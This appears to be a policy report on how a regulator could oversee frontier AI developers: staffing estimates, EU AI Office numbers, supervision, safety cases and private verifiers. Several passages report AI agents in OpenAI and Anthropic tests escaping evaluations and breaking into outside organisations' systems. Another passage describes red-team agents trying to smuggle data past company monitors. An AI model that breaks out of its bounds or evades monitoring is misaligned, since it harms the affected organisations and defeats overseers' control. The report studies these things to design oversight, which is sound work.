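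OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Those monitors were not running on this evaluation. The claim is plausible but perhaps a little overstated, since OpenAI improved the monitoring it used in its investigation after it knew what had happened. More importantly, OpenAI had already received one alert, on 27 June, and had let the run continue. Better monitoring would have helped only if the next person to receive an alert had made a different decision. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run.

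The backup safeguards were also weaker than they appeared. OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, since they would have hidden what the models could do. But it had also left out other protections that its customers' versions have, such as instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So a regulator that could issue only one order might have achieved a good deal by requiring OpenAI to extend some of its existing safeguards to internal evaluations. The order would have had to cover unreleased models, because a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack.

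The number of these failures does not by itself show that a regulator has to fix them all. When safeguards back each other up, an incident happens only if all of them fail, so an investigation will find several failures even if fixing one would have been enough to prevent the incident. The sequence from May to July is stronger evidence for changing several practices together, because detection, escalation and action each broke down at a different time. A regulator that had improved only detection would not have prevented the mistake of 27 June.

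Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the only source for who at OpenAI knew what, and when, is OpenAI itself.

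OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The blog post says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A regulator deciding whether to focus on monitoring or escalation would want to interview the staff involved.

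### Effort follows measurement

Changing one practice can also make others worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output, because most jobs involve several tasks and a reward for one draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and writing. A factory worker on piece rates may produce more goods but of lower quality, or neglect the machines.

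In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer can't see the effort, only noisy signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is what the effort produces on average and ε is random error. The wage is α·x + β, where β is a fixed amount and α sets the reward for each signal. The worker picks the t that maximises α·μ(t) − C(t).

Much of the paper deals with the case in which C depends only on total effort. An extra hour is then equally burdensome for the worker whichever task it goes to, so the worker shifts hours towards the tasks that pay best. Work that doesn't affect any signal earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder an activity is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding other activities that compete with it for the same person's time. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no performance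 pay.

The threat of a fine affects a frontier developer in much the same way as the reward. A regulator can easily check whether a developer met a deadline, but not how carefully an engineer investigated an odd alert. If the same people write the reports and investigate the alerts, a strict deadline may lead to punctual reports but poorer investigations. Anthropic says its old testing interval had much the same effect, though no regulator was involved.

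This gives a regulator a reason to cover several practices, since a rule on only one will pull developers' staff away from the others. But it helps only if the regulator can judge the practices it adds. Adding duties that are easy to check from a desk would pull even more effort away from the work that nobody can measure, so a long list of easy rules could be worse than a short one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest some ways around the problem. An employer can encourage a task indirectly by restricting or removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. At an AI company, the next launch is often the main competitor for safety staff's time. A rule against releasing a model while a serious safety investigation is open would relieve some of the pressure on the investigators, without requiring an official to grade their work. The model also implies that each task should be the responsibility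 of one person, and that easily measured tasks should go to different people from hard-to-measure ones. On that logic, the staff responsible for filing reports on time should not also investigate strange behaviour in models.

The comparison is imperfect because the model describes workers with a fixed capacity for effort, while a company can hire more people. Still, people who can make sense of strange behaviour in AI models are scarce, so a developer probably couldn't avoid the trade-off by hiring in the first year or two.

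### How companies tend to change

Complementarity suggests that companies should change many practices together. In the best-known test of whether they do, *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, Romanelli and Tushman (1994) studied American makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized machines that came between mainframes and personal computers. They tested the theory that organisations go through long stable periods broken by short bursts of radical change. They measured whether changes in areas such as strategy, structure and the distribution of power came close together or were spread out.

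A large majority of the transformations were rapid and covered most or all areas of the firm's activity. Small changes did not gradually add up to a transformation. This partly supports broad reform, and it makes it less likely that a regulator could transform a developer through a long series of small changes.

Part of the result probably follows from the definition, since a firm that changed only its structure would hardly count as transformed. The speed of the changes is more informative. But the study covers one turbulent industry, and the firms were responding to markets and technology rather than carrying out a regulator's orders. It also shows how firms transformed themselves, not whether the broad, rapid changes worked better.

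The result was also weaker in banking, a calmer industry. *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (2005) repeated the test on 50 American bank holding companies, covering 1975 to 1995, and found that some changed in a burst and others gradually. Banks may be the better guide to regulation because they have long been closely supervised, but minicomputer makers are the better guide to fast-moving technology, so neither group matches frontier developers very closely.

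A third possibility is that some firms change all the time. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) argue in *The art of continuous change* that theories of sudden transformation overlook such firms. Anthropic, which keeps rewriting its safety policy, looks much like one of them, at least on paper. A regulator might not need to force sudden change on such a company. It could try to influence revisions the company was going to make anyway, although it would have to keep up with them.

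Romanelli and Tushman also found that transformations were more likely after a major change in a firm's environment or the arrival of a new chief executive. A new law with real penalties might well count as a major change in the environment, but none of the current AI laws and bills would let a regulator replace an AI company's chief executive.

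## How many people, with what skills, would it take?

A regulator would need roughly 25 to 45 specialists, plus lawyers, managers and support staff, to review all eight practice areas at six frontier developers. This estimate is illustrative and depends mostly on how deep each review goes. The AI Office already has about that many people working on the most capable models, though they also have other duties. The regulator proposed in the FRONTIER Act would start with no staff.

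### Five kinds of expertise

The work calls for model evaluation, security, organisational inspection, law and investigation. Probably very few people are good at more than two of these.

Evaluators find out what a model can do and whether the company's own tests would have shown it. An evaluator would notice, for example, that a test never let the model reason step by step. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that people who can evaluate agents are even scarcer than other AI specialists, because agents are so new.

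Security staff check who can copy the model weights and whether an agent can escape the system the company runs it on. They need to be able to attack such a system as well as read a description of it.

Organisational inspectors check whether staff follow the company's procedures. They interview the on-call engineer, compare the logs with the official reports and ask when somebody last stopped a launch. A good inspector might have spent twenty years in chemical plants or banks and not know how to train a model. They would need an evaluator to tell them which answers are implausible.

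Lawyers draft demands and orders that can survive a challenge in court. Investigators reconstruct incidents, often from incomplete records and conflicting witness accounts. One of the most important questions about the Hugging Face incident is why OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, and testing the model would not answer it.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that governments need officials, lawyers, auditors and people who know particular fields, as well as engineers. Public discussion of regulators' staffing is mostly about engineers. The AI Office may lean a little towards technical staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that most of its safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members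 of European Commission’s AI Office*. Gardhouse and colleagues list technology specialists, operations staff, lawyers, policy analysts and economists in the office as a whole. Their list does not include inspectors or investigators, though some of these staff may do that work under another title.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

Most of the staffing figures in press reports on the AI Office are consistent, though they seem to contradict each other. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the most complete breakdown, which a Commission official gave at the end of July 2026. The office had 145 staff in six teams. Two of these teams do the enforcement: regulation and compliance, with 34 people, and AI safety, with 38. The other half of the office works on things like promoting robotics and socially useful AI.

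The lower figures in the press almost certainly count the safety team alone. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for firm enforcement, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives the same figure for those working on the most powerful models. Virkkunen, replying to Parliament, said "over 40". Differences this small could easily come from rounding or counting on different dates. So about 40 people oversee the most capable models, and a little over 70 enforce the Act's rules in some form.

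The other source of confusion is a set of 38 new posts, the same number as the safety team's current staff. AP reported on 31 July that the EU "is now expanding" the office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. A day earlier, Soares wrote that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* supports Soares, describing about 40 contract jobs that would become available across the two teams during 2027. The office therefore began enforcement without the new staff. If it fills all the posts, the two teams will have about 110 people.

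Some of the new staff may also be hired for new duties. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people. According to the Commission's financial statement for that plan, on the Council of the EU's website, the money is for supervising AI systems, such as chatbots from companies that also build the underlying model, and for running a facility where companies can test new systems. It isn't clear whether the 38 posts are the remainder of the 53. If they are, the number of people watching frontier developers will rise by less than the headline figure suggests.

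Outside estimates of what the office needs are much higher. Dagens PS puts the number at over 150. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit, more than twice as many as it has now, and 200 implementing the Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These figures cover different duties, and all come from people who want the Act enforced vigorously. Still, the three larger figures are well above 110.

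Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is larger, though it is a research body that can't compel companies to do anything. In August 2025 it said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI's starting budget was £100 million (about $135 million) and the AI Office's was €46.5 million (about $55 million), though these figures don't show what either spends now. AISI also has priority access to national supercomputers, while Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs. A regulator without enough computing power for long test runs may underestimate what a model can do, because models often succeed at more hacking tasks when testers use more computing power.

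### Pay, vacancies and departures

Gardhouse and colleagues compare base pay for technical staff, converted to dollars:

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 |

The company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary and probably make the real pay gap with the AI Office wider, but EU staff pay very little tax, which probably narrows it. The company figures are also approximate, because they come from what employees report to websites such as Glassdoor.

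The AI Office's difficulty is mainly in hiring and keeping technical staff. It pays lawyers and engineers on the same scale, and AISI offers lawyers about the same, $58,000 to $101,000. A regulator in Brussels can probably hire good lawyers at these rates. But AISI's lowest salary for an experienced security engineer is higher than the AI Office's highest. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

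Some very capable people have joined the AI Office anyway, and Transformer mentions recruits from Google, Oxford and AISI. But hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Office's staff must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities, whereas AISI can hire people from almost anywhere for many technical roles.

The AI Office has hired more slowly than it planned. In September 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, but ten months later it had 145. Senior posts were slow to fill too. In September 2025 the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro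 Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser, so at least that post was filled when enforcement began. The same statement mentions a panel of 60 independent experts who support the office. They can give a second opinion on hard questions, but they can't replace staff who follow one company all year.

### The American offices

The nearest American equivalent of AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Few staffing numbers are public, but its resources have been modest. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024. Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, two of its prominent figures, had left by late July 2026.

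The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have changed this. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale and given it wider powers to charge fees. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, $100 million would pay for 250 specialists, or 125 with half the money left for computing. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year, since an authorisation only permits the spending.

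The FRONTIER Act as introduced dropped nearly all of this. It never mentions CAISI and gives the work to the new Under Secretary, with no authorised funding, no special hiring powers and only narrow fees. The normal federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000, roughly where METR's pay begins. If hiring took as long in Washington as in Brussels, much of the 180 days for writing the first rules could pass before the first specialist arrived.

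The bill leaves much of the detailed checking to private verifiers, which would reduce the number of evaluators the government needs. But the office would still need staff who can decide which verifiers to license and judge the quality of their reports. The Secretary of Commerce could lend it people from CAISI, though CAISI has few to spare. Adding funding and hiring powers to the bill would be easy, and Trahan's rewrite is an obvious opportunity to do so.

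The states have even fewer resources. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, spends most of its time on wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Neither California nor New York has said clearly in public how many specialists will work on frontier developers. Both can manage with fewer people than the AI Office because their laws mostly require them to receive documents and check that companies publish them. They would also need evaluators to judge whether a company's tests are any good.

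### A workload estimate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a regulator oversees six frontier developers and reviews each one in all eight practice areas twice a year, making 96 reviews. Each review takes eight staff-weeks, for example two people for four weeks. The regulator also examines 20 new models a year, at 12 staff-weeks each. After holidays, training and illness, each person has 40 working weeks a year.

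| Work | Calculation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews | 96 × 8 ÷ 40 | 19.2 |
| New models | 20 × 12 ÷ 40 | 6 |
| Total | | 25.2 |
| Total if each regular review takes 16 staff-weeks | | 44.4 |

The length of a review is the least certain number. The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent almost four staff-weeks at OpenAI, not counting preparation or writing, and did not examine its safeguards or remedies. A regulator reviewing agent containment would want to cover more, so eight weeks looks too short and 16 is probably closer to what a serious review needs. Reviews of incident reporting or whistleblower policies might take less.

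The number of companies affects staffing less than one might expect, provided the regulator does only light checks on the smaller ones. With nine frontier developers, the regular reviews would need 29 people instead of 19. In August 2026 the AI Office also sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A two-week check on each of 30 companies once a year would need only one and a half more people.

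The table counts only the people who do the reviews. If a regulator needs one lawyer, investigator or manager for every two reviewers, the totals become about 38 people for the lighter version and 67 for the deeper one. The AI Office's two enforcement teams have just over 70 people. By headcount alone, they could carry out the deeper version, but only if they did nothing else. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office, including duties that have little to do with frontier safety.

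If an office of 150 had 100 reviewers, each regular review could take about 39 staff-weeks, nearly five times the first assumption. People asking for 150 or 200 staff are therefore asking for much closer oversight, a wider range of duties, or both. A regulator with 25 reviewers could still cover all eight areas at all six companies, but its main loss would be the ability to tell whether a safeguard is good or only well described.

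A small team is also vulnerable to departures. If 19 reviewers were spread evenly, each practice area would have about 2.4 people. If one of the security reviewers leaves for a company that pays three times as much, the regulator loses about 40% of its capacity in security until it finds a replacement, which could take most of a year in Brussels. With twice as many reviewers, it would still lose about a fifth.

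### When there is a major incident

A serious incident might take ten people three months to investigate. That would use 100 of the roughly 250 staff-weeks a team of 25 has in a quarter, and the regulator would have to postpone about 12 of the 24 reviews due that quarter. Averaging the work over a year, to 2.5 people, understates this disruption.

The regulator could need to run two investigations of this size at once. On 31 July 2026, about ten days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Investigating both companies would occupy 20 of the 25 staff, leaving five to watch the other four developers. Those developers would most need watching then, since they might well be running similar tests with similar weaknesses.

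The mix of skills would make the shortage worse. An investigation of escaped agents needs nearly all of the regulator's security staff and many of its evaluators, but few of the people who review board oversight, so board reviews could continue while all the security reviews stopped. A regulator could reduce the problem by training people in a second field, keeping a list of outside investigators to call on, or hiring a few more people than the ordinary workload requires. In a quiet year, the extra staff could do deeper reviews.

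### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Other regulators keep staff permanently at the sites they oversee, though the numbers vary widely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and specialists from its regional offices visit for particular inspections. The New York Times reported in 2012 that roughly 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were stationed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank.

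For six frontier developers, the nuclear ratio would mean at least 12 resident inspectors and the JPMorgan ratio would mean 660. The bank figure is surely too high, because AI developers have far fewer employees and lines of business. The nuclear figure is probably too low on its own. A power plant runs for decades on much the same design, so two experienced inspectors with good checklists can notice when something is wrong, but a frontier developer may change its models, tools and internal procedures several times a year. Two residents at each company would be a sensible start if they could call on a few dozen specialists elsewhere.

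Having many examiners doesn't guarantee that any of them is looking in the right place. Regulators had more than a hundred people inside JPMorgan, but The New York Times reported that they had put no examiners in the offices of the chief investment office, the unit whose trades in 2012 ended up losing the bank about $6 billion.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that regulators cannot gather the local, fast-changing knowledge they would need to make detailed decisions about a new technology. He prefers to rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, which courts adapt case by case. If he is right, hiring more people will help a regulator only a little, because the developer's own staff will always know more.

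His argument is strong against a regulator that tries to prescribe how a company should train or monitor its models, but weaker against one that checks the company's own claims. An inspector doesn't need to know the best way to isolate a training system in order to find out that an agent can escape from it. Courts would also need technical experts, and would usually start work after the harm had happened.

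### Few companies, and AI tools

The small number of frontier developers makes the job easier. The same reviewers can return to the same company and learn how it works, and when they find a weakness at one developer, they can look for it at the other five. Touzet recommends that the AI Office concentrate its limited staff on the few providers of the most capable models.

It also makes the regulator cheap relative to the industry. At $400,000 a person, the 67 people in the deeper version of the estimate would cost about $27 million a year, excluding computing costs. Split among six companies, that would be a fee of $4.5 million each, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a "very large" developer. The salaries are affordable, but getting permission to pay them and finding people who will accept them would be harder.

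But having few companies doesn't make each one simpler to inspect. Few people who understand frontier models are available for a regulator to hire, partly because those companies employ most of them.

AI tools could reduce the number of staff needed. Suppose staff spend half of an eight-week review reading documents, logs and transcripts, and AI lets them do that part four times as fast. The review would then take five weeks, and the regular reviews would need 12 people instead of 19. Even if the reading took no time, the regulator would still need almost ten people for the other four weeks of interviews, tests and judgement in each review.

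The savings might also be smaller in practice. Prabhakar and colleagues note that officials have to be able to review and correct an AI system's output, and that takes time. The best tools come from the companies under review, so a regulator might end up using OpenAI's model to read Anthropic's secrets, or to look for faults at OpenAI. It could run an open model on its own computers instead, probably with somewhat worse results. Developers will use the same tools to write longer reports and release models faster. If the number of new models doubled to 40 a year, the regulator would need six more people, which would cancel most of the seven saved.

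## Can a regulator change practices without a rule for each?

A regulator can change many practices without writing a detailed rule for each one, if it can tell good work from bad. It could supervise developers closely, check plans they write for themselves, make them prove a system is safe, or license private experts to judge them. All of these methods need expert officials, though some need fewer than others.

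Suppose a regulator wants developers to get better at monitoring the agents their own staff use. A detailed rule might require software to read every agent's chain of thought and a person to answer each alert within an hour. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. But the software might miss most dangerous behaviour, and an engineer could answer an alert just by closing it. When OpenAI's staff responded to the alert of 27 June, they let the run continue. The rule would also become useless if developers moved to models that don't write out their reasoning in readable words.

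### The company or the model

A rule also has to define whom it covers. Most frontier AI laws base this on the model, usually on how much computing power was used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should base it on the company instead, for example by covering those that spend more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

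OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little computing power to be covered by the main Californian bill of that year. A company may also run hundreds of small models together, and some dangers, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a research secret, don't come from any particular model. American financial regulators often regulate the firm because its products change quickly, whereas drug regulators approve each drug because it changes little after it leaves the factory.

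For monitoring, it is clearly better to regulate companies than models. Developers change their internal agents constantly, so a law about models would invite arguments over whether each prototype counts as a new model. A law about companies could require OpenAI to monitor every agent it runs, including the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A developer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting itself into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience in seeing through such arrangements, and that any attempt would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend far less, but they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

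The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since its thresholds combine a company's spending with the computing power behind its models. But a safety framework need only cover models above the computing threshold, so a developer could leave out a smaller model that its staff use as an agent, even if that model were better at breaking into networks than the larger ones.

### Supervision

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as the power to see a company's internal information without opening a formal investigation, combined with discretion over what to do about it. Bank supervisors already read internal risk assessments, question staff at every level and ask for changes when something worries them. For AI, Wills proposes a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above some computing threshold, unless the company accepts supervision.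 A developer that denied supervisors access could then lose the right to train its next model.

Supervisors who wanted better monitoring would start with regular reports on how many agents each developer runs, how many alerts its monitoring raises and what happens to those alerts. If they noticed that staff closed alerts from evaluations much faster than other alerts, they could ask for the logs, interview the on-call engineers and sit in on the safety team's weekly review. They could suggest a fix informally, insist on it if nothing happened, and delay a launch if that also failed. If one developer had already solved the problem, supervisors could describe the solution to the others in general terms, which Wills sees as a sensible early task.

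The supervisors would not have to know beforehand what good monitoring looks like, and at the moment nobody is entirely sure. Wills thinks this should also appeal to people who worry about premature rules, since officials can watch and learn while imposing very little. But if officials can delay a launch on their own judgement, how much they impose is up to them, and Wills acknowledges that the office's remit may grow.

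Discretion creates other problems. Supervisors may become too deferential, either because they hope to work for a developer that pays several times as much or because they spend every day with its engineers and come to see things their way. Two developers with identical monitoring might face different demands, and neither could be sure in advance what would satisfy the office. The supervisors' files would also describe the weak points of every frontier developer, which would surely make those files a target for foreign hackers.

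To limit capture, bank regulators can move supervisors to a different institution at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a firm they oversaw, and examine one subject at several firms at once. Examining several firms at once suits monitoring well. A team that compared how six developers handled their alerts in the same month would quickly see which one was behind, and would find it harder to treat a favourite leniently. Rotation is harder, because a new supervisor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and an office with two or three security specialists has few people to rotate. Requiring the regulator to give written reasons and letting developers appeal would help against arbitrary demands. Supervisors could reduce leaks by reading sensitive logs on the developer's premises.

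In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could succeed. He concludes that frontier developers meet these conditions. The last condition seems the most doubtful, given how hard regulators find it to hire and keep technical staff.

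### Checking the developer's own plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe a lighter method in general terms in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divide what a firm does into planning, acting and producing results. A rule that prescribes equipment governs how the firm acts, and a limit on pollution governs its results. Management-based regulation governs the planning by requiring the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. The regulator checks the plan and, in the stronger versions, whether the firm carries it out.

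Food safety is one of the main examples. A meat or seafood processor identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets a limit for each, such as a maximum temperature, and records what it does when a reading exceeds the limit. The inspector reads the records, asks about gaps and measures the cold store's temperature, without having to design the factory.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this works best where firms differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and where the regulator cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. Mistral and Anthropic have very different existing practices, and a regulator can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging whether those practices work.

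For internal agents, a developer would list the ways an agent could do harm, then choose checkpoints, such as when staff give an agent internet access. It would limit how many test attacks the monitoring may miss, name the people who can stop a run, and record each alert they receive. The regulator would read the plan and sample the records. It could also arrange a fake alert outside working hours to check who responds.

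SB 53 already works somewhat like this, and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would go further. It lists what a framework must cover, including decisions about internal use, the security of model weights and responses to incidents, but it does not mention monitoring agents. Unless the Under Secretary's rules covered monitoring, a developer could publish a framework that hardly discussed it, and an auditor would still find that the developer had fully complied with its framework.

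A firm can also write an excellent plan and change nothing, but there is some evidence that planning helps anyway. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce pollution. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, even though many of the laws did not require them to carry out the plans. Presumably some managers found savings or easy improvements once they had to look. But the effect seems to have faded after about six years, as one would expect if the easy improvements ran out. A regulator that wanted more than this would have to check that developers carried out their plans, and the plans would have to be specific enough for it to tell.

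### Safety cases

When a regulator relies on plans, the developer can usually carry on unless an official finds something wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the developer may not proceed until the regulator accepts it. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s.

The argument starts with a main claim, such as "our coding agents will not leak model weights". The company divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and states its assumptions. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through a very similar example, in which an agent that a company uses internally might smuggle out sensitive information. A red team, meaning people who attack a system to test it, builds models that try to get data past the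 company's monitoring.

The argument then depends on three claims. The red team's models must be about as good at smuggling as a real rogue agent could be. The monitoring must work at least as well in everyday use as in the test. And the company must be cautious when it uses the test results to estimate how likely a leak is.

The last step can be demanding. If the monitoring catches all of n independent attempts, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below roughly 3/n. After 200 attempts without a miss, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board before the Hugging Face attack, each made one attempt, 18 might get through. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the red team would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss, and the result would hold only for attacks like those it had tried.

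A safety case might have helped OpenAI with the middle claim. OpenAI's newer monitors were not running on the evaluation from which the agents escaped. Anyone writing a safety case would have had to state where the monitors ran, and a competent reader would have asked about the places where they did not.

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to conclude that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that nearly everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. QinetiQ, a company the Ministry of Defence had hired as an independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading the reports.

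Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger. A regulator could also require each developer to pay a separate team to argue that its system is unsafe, and to submit both documents. These measures help only if the regulator's officials can recognise a bad argument.

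Officials would also find it hard to decide how strict to be while the science is young. If they insisted on real proof, they might have to reject every safety case for an advanced agent, which would amount to a ban. If they accepted the best available argument, they might approve a weak one. A narrow claim, such as one about agents that can't reach the model weights or the internet, is much easier to prove than a claim about everything a developer does, which gives the developer a good reason to restrict its agents.

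### Private verifiers

A regulator that can't hire enough experts might rely on private organisations to hire them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several competing private bodies to set safety standards and check each year that developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers could not be sued under tort law when customers misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

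Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient verifier. Ball proposes that if a verifier lost its licence for negligence, all of its clients would lose their legal protection at once, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax verifiers. This incentive is clever but would do little to improve the monitoring of internal agents. Ball would leave developers fully liable for harm from their own use of a model, so better monitoring would give them extra protection only if the verifier made it a condition of the certificate.

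Supporters of verifiers also argue that officials could not write good technical standards even if they had the staff. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a *Washington Examiner* opinion piece on the June draft, says that funding CAISI to run the tests would not work because the tests don't exist yet. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act partly because it keeps detailed standards out of the statute. Outside auditing also has unusually broad support. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both the large developers and safety advocates back it.

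The FRONTIER Act's compulsory verification would explicitly cover developers' internal use of models. To be licensed as a verifier, an organisation would submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A developer would then hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer version. If the verifier later decided that a finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so.

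To check the monitoring of internal agents, a verifier could run a misbehaving agent inside the developer's systems and see whether anyone noticed. If nobody did, the verifier would recommend changes, though the bill itself would not make them binding. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Congress should probably heed this call for stronger public powers because it comes from the main advocate of private verifiers.

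The developer would also choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. The bill offers some protection against this conflict of interest. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are still independent of the industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That should discourage leniency, but it might also encourage verifiers to recommend many changes in every report, so that they could point to a warning whatever went wrong. The developer's staff could then easily overlook the few changes that mattered.

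The threat of losing a licence is also weaker if there are few verifiers. Suppose three verifiers serve six developers. If the government revoked one verifier's licence, the other two would each have to take on half as much work again, and they might not find enough experts to do it. Both the Under Secretary and the verifiers would know this. A simpler remedy would be for the government to assign verifiers and collect the fees itself. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient verifier, but this would remove much of the competition for clients that Ball and Fathom hope will improve verifiers' methods.

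The method is also slow to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If granting that licence took six months and the first report took another six, the government might wait two and a half years after the bill became law to learn how well a developer monitors its agents.

California has made independent audits of AI developers voluntary. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from using anyone who had significant responsibility for the same subject at the developer in the past 12 months. An executive order of 18 September asked officials to consider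 placing verifiers permanently inside frontier developers. These safeguards are sensible, but a developer with poor monitoring can decline the audit.

### Borrowed expertise at Boeing

Aviation is a long-running test of whether a regulator can rely on experts it does not employ. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades let manufacturers' engineers do some of its certification work, because it could never hire enough engineers. From 2009 Boeing held a broad authorisation that let its employees, eventually about 1,500 of them, approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected, managed and paid these employees.

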